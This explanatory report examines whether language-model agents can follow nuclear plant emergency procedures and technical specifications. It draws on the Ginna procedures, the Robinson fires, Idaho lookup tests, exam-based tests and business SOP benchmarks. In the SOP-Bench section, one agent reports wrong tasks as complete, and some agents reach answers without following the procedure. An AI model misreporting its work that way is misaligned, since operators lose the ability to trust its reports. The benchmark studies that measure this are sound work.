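The last misreading comes from the NRC's scan of the foldout page. The software turned the per cent sign into a 4, so "5%" became "54" and "25%" became "254". A level of 254% is obviously impossible, but 54% looks like an ordinary setpoint. Step 8 of the same procedure has the correct 5%, so comparing the two would reveal the error. The scan also lost the exponent from the radiation threshold, which appears as "10+". A later revision of Ginna Station's *Loss of Reactor or Secondary Coolant* has "10+05", or 100,000. In *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection*, from another plant, a subcooling setpoint of 30°F appears as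 "300F".

Random testing would be as weak here as it is for nested required actions. Only three of the 64 combinations of met and unmet conditions allow the crew to stop the pumps, so an agent that always answered "keep running" would score 95% without reading any of the criteria. A useful test would focus on cases where changing one reading changes the answer.

Paraphrasing can also remove the numbers. An unofficial online rewrite of a loss-of-coolant procedure, *E 1*, requires only that pressure be stable or rising and that the pressuriser level be "on-scale or recovering". An agent with only this version might stop the pumps at 1,000 psig or at a pressuriser level of 2%, neither of which Ginna's criteria allow.

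An agent also has to use the right plant's setpoints. Unofficial study notes for another plant, *EOP-TRIP-3 — SI Termination*, describe a 2023 examination question about a small leak at the top of the pressuriser. Coolant pressure was stable at 1,450 psig, with 10°F of subcooling and a rising pressuriser level of 30%. These readings met that plant's criteria for stopping safety injection, but at Ginna the pressure would have been too low.

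In the examination question, reducing injection would make pressure fall again, and the crew would have to move to another procedure. The crew's decision to stop was still correct when they made it.

The crew does not restart the pumps just because the plant no longer meets the criteria for stopping them. At Ginna, the crew restarts them if the subcooling margin falls below zero or if the normal charging pumps cannot keep the pressuriser level above its setpoint. Coolant pressure and heat sink are not restart criteria. If pressure drops to 1,600 psig after the pumps stop, while the margin stays positive and the level holds at 20%, the plant meets neither the stopping criteria nor the restart criteria, so the pumps stay off. An agent that applied only the stopping criteria would wrongly restart them.

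### Errors over time

In nine places, the right column of Ginna's procedure lets the crew move on and return later to unfinished work. Step 15 checks that the pressuriser level is above 13%. If it is not, the crew continues with Step 17 and does Step 16 WHEN the level rises above 13%. Step 16 restores letdown, the normal flow of water out of the coolant system.

If an agent treats WHEN as IF, it checks the level once, finds it too low and never returns to Step 16. The charging pumps keep adding water while the normal outlet stays closed. An agent that treats WHEN as an instruction to wait will hold the crew at Step 15 and delay every later step.

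Unfinished steps can also depend on one another. Suppose the plant loses instrument air, the compressed air that operates many of its valves. At Step 5d, the crew moves on, but when the air returns they have to reset the relays for the valve that lets air into the containment building and check that the valve is open (Steps 5e and 5f). At Step 14a, the air is still out, so the crew skips to Step 19 and has to do Steps 14 to 18 later.

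The air returns while the crew is at Step 27. An agent that remembers only the more recent instruction goes back to Step 14a, which checks whether the containment air valve is open. If the valve is still closed because nobody did Step 5e, the check fails and the right column sends the crew to Step 19 again, to wait for air that has already returned. Letdown stays out of service, although the agent has followed the text of Step 14a exactly.

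Forgetting a continuous action can have more immediate consequences. Step 8 is an instruction to monitor the criteria for restarting safety injection, and Step 30 repeats it. If the subcooling margin disappears while the crew is on Step 22, they have to restart the pumps at once. An agent that follows each instruction only when it reaches that step would not check the criteria again until Step 30.

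An agent also has to track setpoints that change with containment pressure. A pressuriser level of 20% is acceptable while containment pressure is 3 psig. If containment pressure rises to 5 psig, the setpoint becomes 30%, and the same level is too low. The crew then has to raise the level with the charging pumps and, if that fails, restart safety injection. An agent that saved "pressuriser level acceptable" without the containment pressure would have no reason to check again.

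An agent can make errors at transitions by returning from one that was final or by staying in a document that it should have used only briefly. If safety injection has to restart, the crew goes to Step 1 of the loss-of-coolant procedure. A program might treat this like a subroutine, finish that procedure and return to Step 9 of the one it left, where the steps assume that the pumps can stay off. When air pressure is low, Step 5d refers the crew to the abnormal procedure for instrument air while the emergency procedure continues. An agent that stayed in the abnormal procedure would leave the emergency steps unfinished.

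### How often people miss a step

Human reliability analysts estimate how often trained operators make such errors. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC puts the chance of omitting an item from a written procedure at about 1 in 1,000 if the list is short and the operator ticks off each item. For a list of more than ten items, it is about 3 in 1,000 with ticking and 1 in 100 without. The handbook gives an uncertainty of roughly a factor of three either way, and the figures rest largely on expert judgement. Newer projects, including the NRC's SACADA and South Korea's HuREX, collect simulator records so that analysts can use observed errors instead.

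These small rates add up over a long procedure. If each of Ginna's 31 steps counts as one item and the errors are independent, the chance of omitting at least one is about 9% when steps are ticked off and 27% when they aren't. In a real event the crew would skip some steps and repeat others, and colleagues would catch some of the omissions.

The estimates give a rough standard for an agent's omissions. To show with 95% confidence that an agent omits fewer than 3 steps in 1,000, a tester would need about 1,000 steps in a row without an omission, which is 33 complete runs through the Ginna procedure. Two or three perfect runs would be very weak evidence that the agent is as reliable as a careful operator. Misread conditions would need separate tests because the handbook's omission rates do not cover them.

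### The fires at H. B. Robinson

On the evening of 28 March 2010, a cable fault at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina started a fire and caused a reactor trip. NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010) reconstructs what the crew did next from plant data and interviews. The loss of power had left a group of drain valves open, so steam kept flowing through them to the condenser. The crew never noticed that the reactor coolant was cooling by more than the 100°F an hour that the plant's technical specifications allowed. Eight minutes after the fault, low coolant pressure started safety injection automatically.

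Two crew members said they had expected safety injection because the cooldown matched their simulator training. But the training scenario had started at 50% power, and at full power the same failure was less likely to lead to safety injection. The crew members matched the event to a familiar pattern and did not look for evidence against it. The cooldown ended about 33 minutes after the fault, when an instrument bus happened to lose power and the main steam valves closed.

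Robinson's main emergency procedure, Path-1, was a flowchart. Other plants also used flowcharts, and the NRC had published a two-volume report on how to design them. The inspectors found that Path-1 did not consistently give acceptance criteria or alternative actions. The foldout page had criteria for isolating the steam path but no alternative if the valves had no power. Closing the main steam valves would have stopped the cooldown, but the crew relied only on actions stated explicitly in the emergency procedures. An agent that followed the same text perfectly could have let the cooldown continue, because the text included no suitable response if an action did not produce the expected result.

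The crew also missed a time limit. Path-1 required someone to restart the battery chargers within 30 minutes of losing power, because the batteries were rated to last one hour. The supervisor did not know that an operator was free to do it, and one charger stayed off for 39 minutes. The shift manager's frequent briefings had also interrupted the crew as they worked through the procedure.

At 21:26, the crew switched from the emergency procedures to GP-004, a normal operating procedure that assumed an undamaged plant. About an hour later, the operators followed its step to reset the generator lockout relays, which had tripped during the first fault. A transformer fault signal was still present, and a control room alarm showed it. The reset sent power back into the damaged equipment and started a second fire.

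GP-004 included the step to reset the relays but no caution to check for remaining faults first. Comparing the crew's action with the wording of the step would have found no discrepancy. The crew's mistake was to use the procedure before assessing the damage, which the alarm response procedures could have helped them do. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage from the event at 4.2 in 100,000, although the reactor exceeded no safety limit and released no measurable radioactive material.

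The inspection team gathered facts and did not decide whether anyone had broken the rules. According to Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC*, the NRC later issued a "white" finding because the plant did not adequately implement required procedures after the trip. White is the second-lowest level on the NRC's four-colour scale. A separate white finding concerned the plant's training on reactor coolant pump seals.

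## Tests of looking up plant limits and answering operator examination questions

Before a crew can apply a limit, someone has to find the correct value for that plant. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested language models on this lookup task in 2025. In July 2026, another group gave a model the reactor fundamentals exams that the NRC used to set for trainee operators. Neither study required a model to work through a procedure or track a completion time, so the results mostly concern prerequisites for those tasks.

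### A search through 6,662 pages

The Idaho researchers wanted to help plants apply for power uprates, which raise the maximum power at which a reactor may run. An uprate requires a licence amendment, and recent applications typically exceed 100 pages. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) picked the Farley plant in Alabama at random from recent small uprates. They built a searchable collection of 20 PDF files containing Farley's technical specifications, its safety analysis report and the bases of the standard specifications. They left out Farley's uprate application to see whether a model could recover its facts from the other documents.

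The generic bases were included because plants' own bases are usually not public, and the generic ones contain facts that a drafter needs. In their longer report of September 2025, Mapes and colleagues give the example of a figure of 102% of rated power in Farley's application. The figure comes from the standard bases and does not appear to be in Farley's technical specifications. Removing every generic document would have removed it.

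Over the whole project, the team tried three search methods: word matching, a general-purpose model that the laboratory had trained further, and a model from the company Atomic Canyon that specialises in nuclear vocabulary. The model that wrote the answers was either a small one that ran on the laboratory's own computers, such as Microsoft's Phi-3, or AiVA, an in-house service based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Small local models matter because plants cannot send some of their documents to an outside service.

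Phi-3 wrote the answers in the first tests. Its instructions were to say "I don't know" if unsure and not to invent information. An expert compared the answers with one sentence from Farley's application, which states that the containment spray system keeps the containment building below its design pressure of 54 psig during a loss of coolant or a main steam line break.

The system passed a trial question about how evenly power is spread across the core. But the researchers had written the question by rewording a sentence from the standard bases, so the search only had to find an almost identical sentence. Someone in a control room asking about a fault would rarely know the document's wording.

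### The generic 55 and Farley's 54

The team then asked for the peak design pressure of the containment. The search returned a passage from the standard bases, which gives the highest pressure in the worst loss-of-coolant accident as [44.1] psig and the design pressure as [55] psig. The model answered 55 psig. Farley's safety analysis report gives 54 psig on page 6.2-6, which takes precedence because it is specific to the plant.

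The model read the passage correctly in most respects. It chose the design pressure rather than the accident pressure and gave the right unit, but it left out the square brackets. Without them, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the number is a placeholder or a limit. The number matches the retrieved passage, so a check on the answer also has to cover the choice of document.

An error of 1 psig is small, but it is in the unsafe direction because it overstates the building strength that Farley's analysis supports. The same mistake with the bracketed temperatures that separate the operating modes could change which limits apply.

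The question had not named the plant, which may have made the generic passage look like a good match. In the September report, the researchers asked for the peak design pressure of "the Farley nuclear plant containment". The search returned an irrelevant document, and the model replied that it didn't know. Mapes and colleagues count both results as wrong-document failures, but an operator told "I don't know" would open the controlled copy, and might accept 55 psig without checking it.

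AiVA gave the right value for Farley without searching any documents, but it cited no page that a user could check. When the researchers asked it about other plants, most of its answers were wrong.

### Four other failures

The conference paper describes five types of failure, each with one example. The 55 psig answer illustrates retrieval of the wrong document. The remaining four are:

- Misinterpreting the retrieved text. Given only the words "Peak design pressure containment", the system found the right page and answered 54 psig, but added that the value was in Table 6.2-6. The table does not contain it.
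- Answering from training. The researchers asked whether the containment spray system keeps the pressure below the design value. The search returned irrelevant text, and the model gave a correct answer from what it had learned in training, with no source from the plant. The relevant sentence was on page 6.2-37 of the safety analysis report. Writing out the system's name instead of its abbreviation did not help the search find it.
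- Inventing a fact. Asked whether the spray raises or lowers the peak pressure during a loss of coolant or an "MSLB", the model correctly answered that it lowers it. But it expanded MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak", when the letters stand for main steam line break, a serious accident.
- Declining to answer. When the researchers asked directly what MSLB means, the search returned irrelevant text and the model said it did not know. The meaning was on page 6.2-31, where an ordinary text search could have found it.

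Judged only on the main answer, three of these five responses were correct, one was wrong and one was a refusal. *Use of AI for Interpreting Technical Specifications for Power Uprates* (Mapes, 2025), a set of conference slides, records an expert's verdict on each. In the three correct cases, the expert accepted the main answer but objected to the source or to a detail, so a drafter could not have put any of them into an application without further checking.

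In September the team changed its mind about the table and blamed the safety analysis report, which describes the accident pressure as "below the design pressure of 54 psig, as shown in table 6.2-6". On that view, the model repeated an error in its source and should have checked the table. Another possible reading is that the table shows the calculated accident pressure and the model attached the reference to the wrong number. A more capable model would avoid that misreading, but it would still repeat an error in the report if it trusted the report.

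The September report also drops refusals from the list, leaving four types. Because the researchers worded some questions to bring out particular failures, the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

In another test, the researchers removed a design temperature and a design pressure from a passage in the uprate application for the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, then asked the models to restore them from the plants' safety analysis report. The search model that the laboratory had trained picked ten of 10,530 pages, including the one with the answer. AiVA used them to give the correct values, 650°F and 2,500 psia (pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum), but the small Phi models failed. The results were the same when a person chose 14 likely pages instead, so finding the right page was not enough to answer correctly.

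Even AiVA could not reliably take a number from the right plant. The researchers gave it passages from other plants' applications as examples and asked it to write the corresponding passage for Farley. It gave the maximum temperature of the coolant returning to the reactor as 554.2°F, but Farley's application gives 541.1°F. With ten retrieved pages of Farley documents added, it wrote 553.8°F. Both drafts also described reviews that nobody had carried out.

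### One question about six containments

In February 2025, the Idaho researchers had access to OpenAI's most advanced models during an event for 1,000 scientists at US national laboratories. They asked each model for the peak design pressure of the containment at several plants, and an expert found the correct values in the plants' safety analysis reports. The six rows cover 11 reactors, or about 12% of the US fleet. The deep research versions spend about eight minutes on each question, planning their work and analysing documents before answering. All pressures are in psig.

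| Plant | Correct value | o1-pro | o3-mini-high | o3-mini-high, deep research | o1-pro, deep research | AiVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | 59 | 59 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Braidwood 1 and 2 | 50 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Farley 1 and 2 | 54 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| Catawba 1 and 2 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Millstone 2 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| Millstone 3 | 45 | 50 | 39 | 45 | 42 | 50 |
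| Rows correct | | 2 (33%) | 2 (33%) | 6 (100%) | 4 (67%) | 2 (33%) |

Without deep research, o1-pro answered 50 for four of the six plants. This was correct only for Braidwood, so that answer may have been a default that happened to be right. Most of the wrong values in the table look plausible for a containment. Five of the 14 wrong values are too high, including AiVA's 60 for Braidwood, which is 20% above the real design pressure.

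The perfect score is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that was right only 61% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting six out of six, and this was the best of five results. Mapes and colleagues also added "in psig" to the question about Braidwood, which should have made it easier because it only named the unit of pressure, but the top-scoring model then gave incorrect answers.

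Eight minutes is acceptable for someone drafting an application over several months, but during the Robinson fire, safety injection started eight minutes after the cable fault.

### When retrieval lowered the score

The researchers used a larger, automated test for models that they could run unattended. One model extracted 450 facts from Farley's 150-page application, three from each page, and turned them into questions. A different model, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the original facts. Answers that only repeated the question scored an average of 5.

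| Model | No retrieval | Word matching | Atomic Canyon search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiVA | 58.7 | 52.7 | 46.3 |
| Phi-3.5, trained further on NRC documents | 49.4 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 32.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 |

No model reached a score of 60. Retrieval lowered AiVA's score by 6 points with word matching and by more than 12 with the specialised nuclear search. It raised the score of the weakest model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, by 11 points with word matching and 8.4 with the nuclear search. A likely explanation, which the test did not check, is that AiVA could already produce many of the facts without retrieval and irrelevant pages made its answers worse, while the smaller model could produce so few that even imperfect pages helped.

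The scores are not percentages of correct answers. A grader that judges closeness might give a high mark to 55 psig when the correct value is 54, but a plant would have to treat that answer as wrong. The application was also public, so the models may have seen it in training. A model that scored below 60 is unlikely to have memorised the whole document, but it could still have remembered parts of it. Mapes and colleagues go further and argue that scores below 60 rule out memorisation.

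### A limit curve and a damaged "when"

Some limits in technical specifications are curves on a graph. The Idaho researchers showed one of these graphs to Phi-3.5 Vision, a model that can read images. The graph had a separate line for each pressure, and the acceptable region lay below the line for the current pressure. The model answered that the acceptable region was below the 2,400 psia line, as if that line applied at every pressure.

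This resembles using normal setpoints in adverse containment conditions, because in both cases the limit depends on another reading. On graphs of this kind that show limits for protecting the reactor core, the permitted temperature normally falls as pressure falls. If the researchers' graph was one of these, the model's answer would have allowed too high a temperature at any pressure below 2,400 psia.

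Scanned text caused simpler errors. The team compared five text-extraction programs and judged PDFPlumber the best compromise between quality and availability. In a surveillance requirement on steam generator water level, the scanned text still contained "SJRVEILLANCE" for "SURVEILLANCE" and "vtan required" for what must have been "when required". The second error damaged the condition that determines whether the requirement applies, so a program searching for the word "when" would miss it.

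In Farley's application, CRDM (control rod drive mechanism) appears as "CROM" in two places. An exact search for "CRDM" would miss both. This error is harder to notice than "SJRVEILLANCE" because "CROM" looks as plausible as "CRDM" to a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation.

### Design facts and newer models

Containment design pressure is unusually simple to look up because it is one number for each plant, with no mode of applicability, time limit or exception. The expert took all six reference values from safety analysis reports rather than technical specifications. That suits uprate work. Farley's application mentions the safety analysis report 182 times and the technical specifications only 50 times, and the uprate changed fewer than 20 words of the specifications. An operator with a failed pump would have to find the limit, decide whether it applies and work out a deadline. The Idaho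 tests cover only the first of these steps.

The models also dated from early 2025. Newer ones would probably do better on the six containments, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026. The closest later work is a case study in the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), in which a team connected a drafting tool to a single authoritative source of engineering data and used it to write a chapter of a safety analysis. The team had to work within a US government cloud service, where the choice of models and the maturity of the software limited the results. A plant with similar restrictions could not assume that its system would perform as well as the latest public model.

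### An open model takes the operator fundamentals papers

Because of that restriction, Hwang and colleagues chose Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, and ran it offline on a single workstation. They tested it on the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination, which covered plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics until the NRC discontinued it in March 2022. Each exam had 50 questions with four options, and candidates needed at least 80% to pass, with no rounding up.

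The researchers used every examination paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. Three questions were marked as deleted in the public copies, which left 697. For each question, a word-matching search retrieved four passages from seven volumes of the US Department of Energy's engineering handbooks. The researchers compared fixed 1,000-character passages, which overlapped by 200 characters, with passages divided by the handbooks' section headings.

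They also fine-tuned the model, training it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written a worked explanation for each question after receiving the correct answer. In a variant, the training examples also included retrieved passages.

| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Questions correct | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no retrieval | 51.9% | 0 |
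| Original, fixed-length passages | 62.3% | 0 |
| Original, passages by section | 64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed-length passages | 79.8% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, passages by section | 77.6% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, fixed-length | 77.5% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, by section | 75.5% | 4 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy more than retrieval did, adding almost 24 percentage points when used alone. Retrieval added 10 to 13 points to the original model but only 2 to 4 after fine-tuning. As in the Idaho test, retrieval helped most when the model had the least relevant knowledge, but here it did not reduce overall accuracy in any matched comparison. This is possibly because the handbooks cover general engineering that applies to every plant, so even an unhelpful passage would not give the model another plant's limit.

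The fine-tuned model did better with fixed-length passages, while the original model did better with section-length ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the original model needed a complete explanation, while the fine-tuned model needed only a particular fact. This may not hold for technical specifications, because a fixed-length passage can end before the note that suspends a required action.

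The best version's overall score was close to the pass mark, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.6% to 82.6%. It scored 80.2% on the pressurised water reactor questions, passing by one question. It passed 8 of the 14 exam papers, and the researchers point out that nobody would call a human candidate with that record reliably qualified.

Some training questions may have been too similar to test questions. The researchers removed exact matches, but the NRC used to make new questions by modifying old ones. When they also excluded 93 test questions that closely resembled training questions, the best score barely changed, from 79.77% to 79.80%. Close copies do not seem to explain the result.

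On the 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the original model scored 48%, near its usual level, but the best version scored 68%, more than 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The researchers concluded that the question bank used for training had probably covered some of the exam's topics poorly. A plant that fine-tuned a model on its own procedures could have the same problem with a rarely used procedure, and a good average score would hide it.

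### Questions with pictures

Of the 697 questions, 136 included a figure, such as a piping diagram or a graph. The original model correctly answered 71% of the questions with figures but only 47% of the text-only questions. The best version answered 83% of the text-only questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions with figures fell to 68%, a drop of four correct answers.

The researchers trained only the language parts of the model and left its image-processing parts unchanged. Their retrieval system also supplied text without the handbooks' figures. Fixed-length passages lowered the original model's accuracy by almost 9 points on questions with figures but raised it by 15 points on the rest. The two groups contain different questions, so comparing them does not isolate how well the model reads images. But all the gains came from text-only questions, and a plant that uses limit curves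 or flowchart procedures would need to test those separately.

### From examination questions to procedure steps

Passing the fundamentals examination was only part of qualifying as an operator. Human candidates were tested on emergency procedures and technical specifications later, in a written examination specific to their plant and an operating test, so Hwang and colleagues have no separate results for either topic.

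The knowledge that the fundamentals examination tests is still useful, because a model that does not understand subcooling is unlikely to notice that a subcooling setpoint of 300°F must be a scanning error. But a fundamentals question can test whether the model knows what subcooling is, while a step in an emergency procedure requires the crew to calculate it from current readings, compare it with the right plant's setpoint and act on the result. The examination also gives the model four options, one of which is correct. In an emergency procedure, the model has to find the step first, and sometimes the correct response is to leave the procedure.

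Examination questions are also independent of one another, whereas isolating the wrong steam generator during a procedure changes the plant for every later step. If an agent carried out each step correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete Ginna's 31-step procedure without a mistake about once in 1,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need to get almost 98% of steps right. These figures show how far an examination pass mark is from the reliability that a long procedure requires, but they do not predict how Gemma would perform, because examination questions are not equivalent to steps. Tests in other industries that require agents to follow written procedures from start to finish come closer to measuring that reliability.

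Other nuclear question sets leave the same gap. *NuclearQAv2* has 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook, of which 750 have yes-or-no answers, 206 need a number and 283 need a few words. Every question had to be answerable without the source text, which makes marking easier but excludes questions whose answers depend on the plant, such as the design pressure of "the containment". *NuclearQAv2* also accepts small numerical differences to allow for rounding. That is reasonable for a calculation, but for a plant limit, a tolerance of 2% would accept 55 psig in place of 54.

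A high examination score is weak evidence that a model will use the document it has been given, because a correct answer gets the same mark whether it came from the retrieved passage or from training. Hwang and colleagues could not tell which source their model had used. This hardly matters for a question about thermodynamics, but answering a question about a plant limit from training is one of the Idaho failures, even when the answer is correct.

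## Benchmarks of agents following written procedures in other industries

To follow a procedure, an agent has to choose branches, keep steps in order and compare readings with thresholds. Each choice affects what it should read next, unlike in a single search for a design pressure or a multiple-choice exam question. The published tests of this skill mostly use business procedures, for work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft. Companies call these documents standard operating procedures (SOPs), so several of the benchmarks have similar names.

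### Two sets of business procedures

Amazon researchers first released *SOP-Bench* in 2025. The latest version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks based on 13 procedures. Experts in each field drafted the procedures. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, then refined the wording and generated test data and tools, which the experts checked. The tools return stored answers instead of querying a live system. The researchers included vague instructions, irrelevant details and useless tools because real business procedures have them.

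They tested 11 models with two kinds of agent. A function-calling agent calls tools until it has an answer, and a ReAct agent also writes out its reasoning before each call.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The researchers started with 300,000 logged requests that the company's departments had sent to language models. They selected 23 common situations and wrote 397 tasks, with procedures averaging 5,040 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). The model gets the procedure and some input, usually a conversation with a customer, and must return the correct decision in a fixed format. It has no tools. The researchers tested 18 models. The conference version (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the same 397 tasks but also counts 3,422 subtasks within them.

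SOPBench, spelled without a hyphen, is a separate customer-service benchmark. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compile, Then Page* to test procedures compiled into executable pseudo-code.

### Success rates

Claude 4 Opus had the highest average on SOP-Bench, completing 72% of tasks correctly as a ReAct agent and 68% as a function-calling agent. Its success rates varied widely between procedures.

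| SOP-Bench procedure | Average of the agents tested | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse, simple version | 94.3% | 98% |
| Patient intake | 88.1% | 100% |
| Warehouse package inspection | 43.5% | 69% |
| Aircraft inspection | 33.4% | 99% |
| Video annotation | 27.8% | 58% |

On the same aircraft inspection procedure, Claude 4 Opus scored 45% with function calling and 97% with ReAct. In a separate comparison of ReAct agents, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 68%, four points below the older Claude 4 Opus. A plant that replaced either the model or the code around it would therefore have to test the agent again.

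The agents rarely reported that they had failed. Claude 4 Opus marked almost every task as complete, including the roughly 30% that it got wrong, so an operator who relied on it to report when it was stuck would have had almost no warning.

Extra tools also caused errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 20.8% of video annotation tasks when it had 26 tools, only six of which were relevant, and on 37% when it had just those six. A control room agent with access to thousands of plant signals might have similar trouble choosing the right one.

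DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking had the best SOP-Maze score, 46 out of 100. But a wrong answer in the right format earned 20% of the marks, so a model could score close to 20 without making any correct decisions. The top three models each got 127 to 132 of the 397 tasks fully right, or about a third.

### How agents leave the procedure

Wang and colleagues classified the errors of the top three models. Claude Opus 4 gave 227 wrong answers in the correct format. In 151 of them, it took the wrong branch or jumped to a step out of order, which they call route blindness. It misunderstood the conversation in 149, for example by taking sarcasm literally, and made calculation errors in 60. Some answers had more than one kind of error.

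In procedures with long chains of steps, models often skipped intermediate steps because they incorrectly treated the conditions for a later step as already met. Once a model took the wrong branch, it usually stayed on it. Models also tended to follow a general rule over a more specific one. For example, when told to prioritise Step 9 if Steps 3 and 9 both applied, they often chose Step 3. Ginna's note suspending the status tree rule during a loss of all AC power is a similar exception to a general rule.

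Poor arithmetic did not cause most of the calculation errors. In one task, the model had to use timestamps to calculate how long a customer had waited for a reply. Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time when given the full procedure. When the researchers removed the procedure and asked the question directly, all three models reached 90%. An agent that can subtract one time from another may still miscalculate a completion time when the times are spread through several pages of conditions.

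The order in which a procedure lists its branches can also matter. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reran most of SOP-Bench with four models that anyone can download. In a customer-service procedure, a model matched the conditions for escalating a case before checking whether the case was already resolved. Putting the "resolved" branch first removed most of the problem, and another program made the change within 60 seconds. At a nuclear plant, someone would first have to evaluate such a change under 10 CFR 50.59.

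### Right answers without the procedure

SOP-Bench scores only the final answer, so an agent can score well without following the procedure. To check whether agents followed it, Schabert and Peters recorded which tools each agent called. They counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. This standard is lenient because the order of the calls and the values the agent entered are not checked.

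Even so, in a procedure for checking the identity of business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that failed this standard. The share was 48% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four models. Across all the procedures, runs that reached a correct answer but failed the standard made up only 2.1% to 4.5% of the total.

A control room agent could do the same with the criteria for stopping safety injection. In most simulated events, it might correctly guess that the pumps can stop, based on similar events it has seen. It would guess wrong in the unusual events that the criteria are meant to catch. The crew at Robinson made this kind of mistake when a familiar training scenario led them to expect safety injection.

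A defect in SOP-Bench can reward agents for departing from the written procedure. In the warehouse procedure, a faulty tool decides whether a barcode matches by checking whether the purchase order number is odd or even. According to Schabert and Peters, an agent that follows the procedure gets the wrong answer in 41% of cases, so it can score only about 59%. The best agent tested by Nandi and colleagues scored 69%. If the tool had the same fault during their tests, that agent got some of its answers right by not following the procedure.

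Schabert and Peters also tried giving the agents one step at a time, with a separate program releasing the next step only after the agent reported on the current one. Correct answers that bypassed the procedure fell to 0.2–0.3% of runs. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, improved from 61.0% to 67.5% on the score that counted only answers backed by the procedure. The stronger models did not improve significantly, and GLM 5 dropped by almost three points.

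Accuracy fell most where a procedure branched. On the harder referral abuse procedure, which has 12 decision points, it fell by an average of 14 percentage points because the agents could no longer look ahead. Emergency procedures branch often, so hiding later steps could cause errors as well as prevent them.

### Exceptions and nested conditions

Business procedures combine many difficulties at once. A few newer tests isolate conditional logic.

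*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". LCO 3.0.6 has a similar structure, because its exception for a pump that has only lost its cooling water no longer fully applies if the plant has lost a safety function.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on an invented law about certifying spacecraft crews. The researchers then ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and the model got all 70 repeats wrong. If the errors had been random, at a rate of about 10%, it would have got around 63 right. A longer prompt that warned about the problem reduced the original seven errors to four but introduced 20 new ones in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 65%.

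By April, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed and nobody had announced a new version. The improvement is welcome, but a plant would have tested one agent in March and been using another in April. A model running on the plant's own computers would stay the same until someone replaced it. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is developing a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in the result.

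Other tests measure accuracy as conditions or rules become more deeply nested:

- In *IFHierBench* (2026), a model has to satisfy every instruction in a prompt. With no nesting, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 86.7% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 78.7%. With one level of nesting, they fell to 49.3% and 42.0%.
- In *RuleWeaver* (2026), models have to find the rules that apply to a situation and combine them. The average score was 68.1 for chains of two rules, 40.0 for three and 31.2 for four. Even when a model had found every relevant rule, about three quarters of its answers had errors in connecting the steps.
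- *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses true-or-false questions about chains of logical deductions. Several models were close to guessing beyond a depth of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to about 12, and GPT-5.5 up to 16.

These depths are not comparable, because a "level" is a different amount of work in each test. Ginna's criteria for stopping safety injection nest only two levels deep. This looks easy compared with 16 logical deductions, but hard given the drop in *IFHierBench*. *RuleWeaver*'s result is probably the most relevant to technical specifications, where an agent has to find a table row, a note and a general rule from another section, and then combine them. Newer models may do better, but a plant would need to test them on its own text.

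### The arithmetic of a long procedure

If an agent carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it completes a 30-step procedure without an error about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
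| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To complete 95% of 30-step runs without an error, an agent would need to get 99.83% of steps right, which is about one error in 585 steps.

The formula makes length look more important than it is. On SOP-Bench, the harder referral abuse procedure has 28 steps, and agents completed an average of 84% of its tasks. The video annotation procedure has only eight steps, with two decision points, but agents completed an average of 28% of its tasks. If every step had to be right, these results would imply an accuracy per step of 99.4% for referral abuse and 85% for video annotation. The procedures also differ in many other ways, including the number of tools and the length of the text, so it is unclear which difference matters most. But an agent's accuracy per step on one procedure is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

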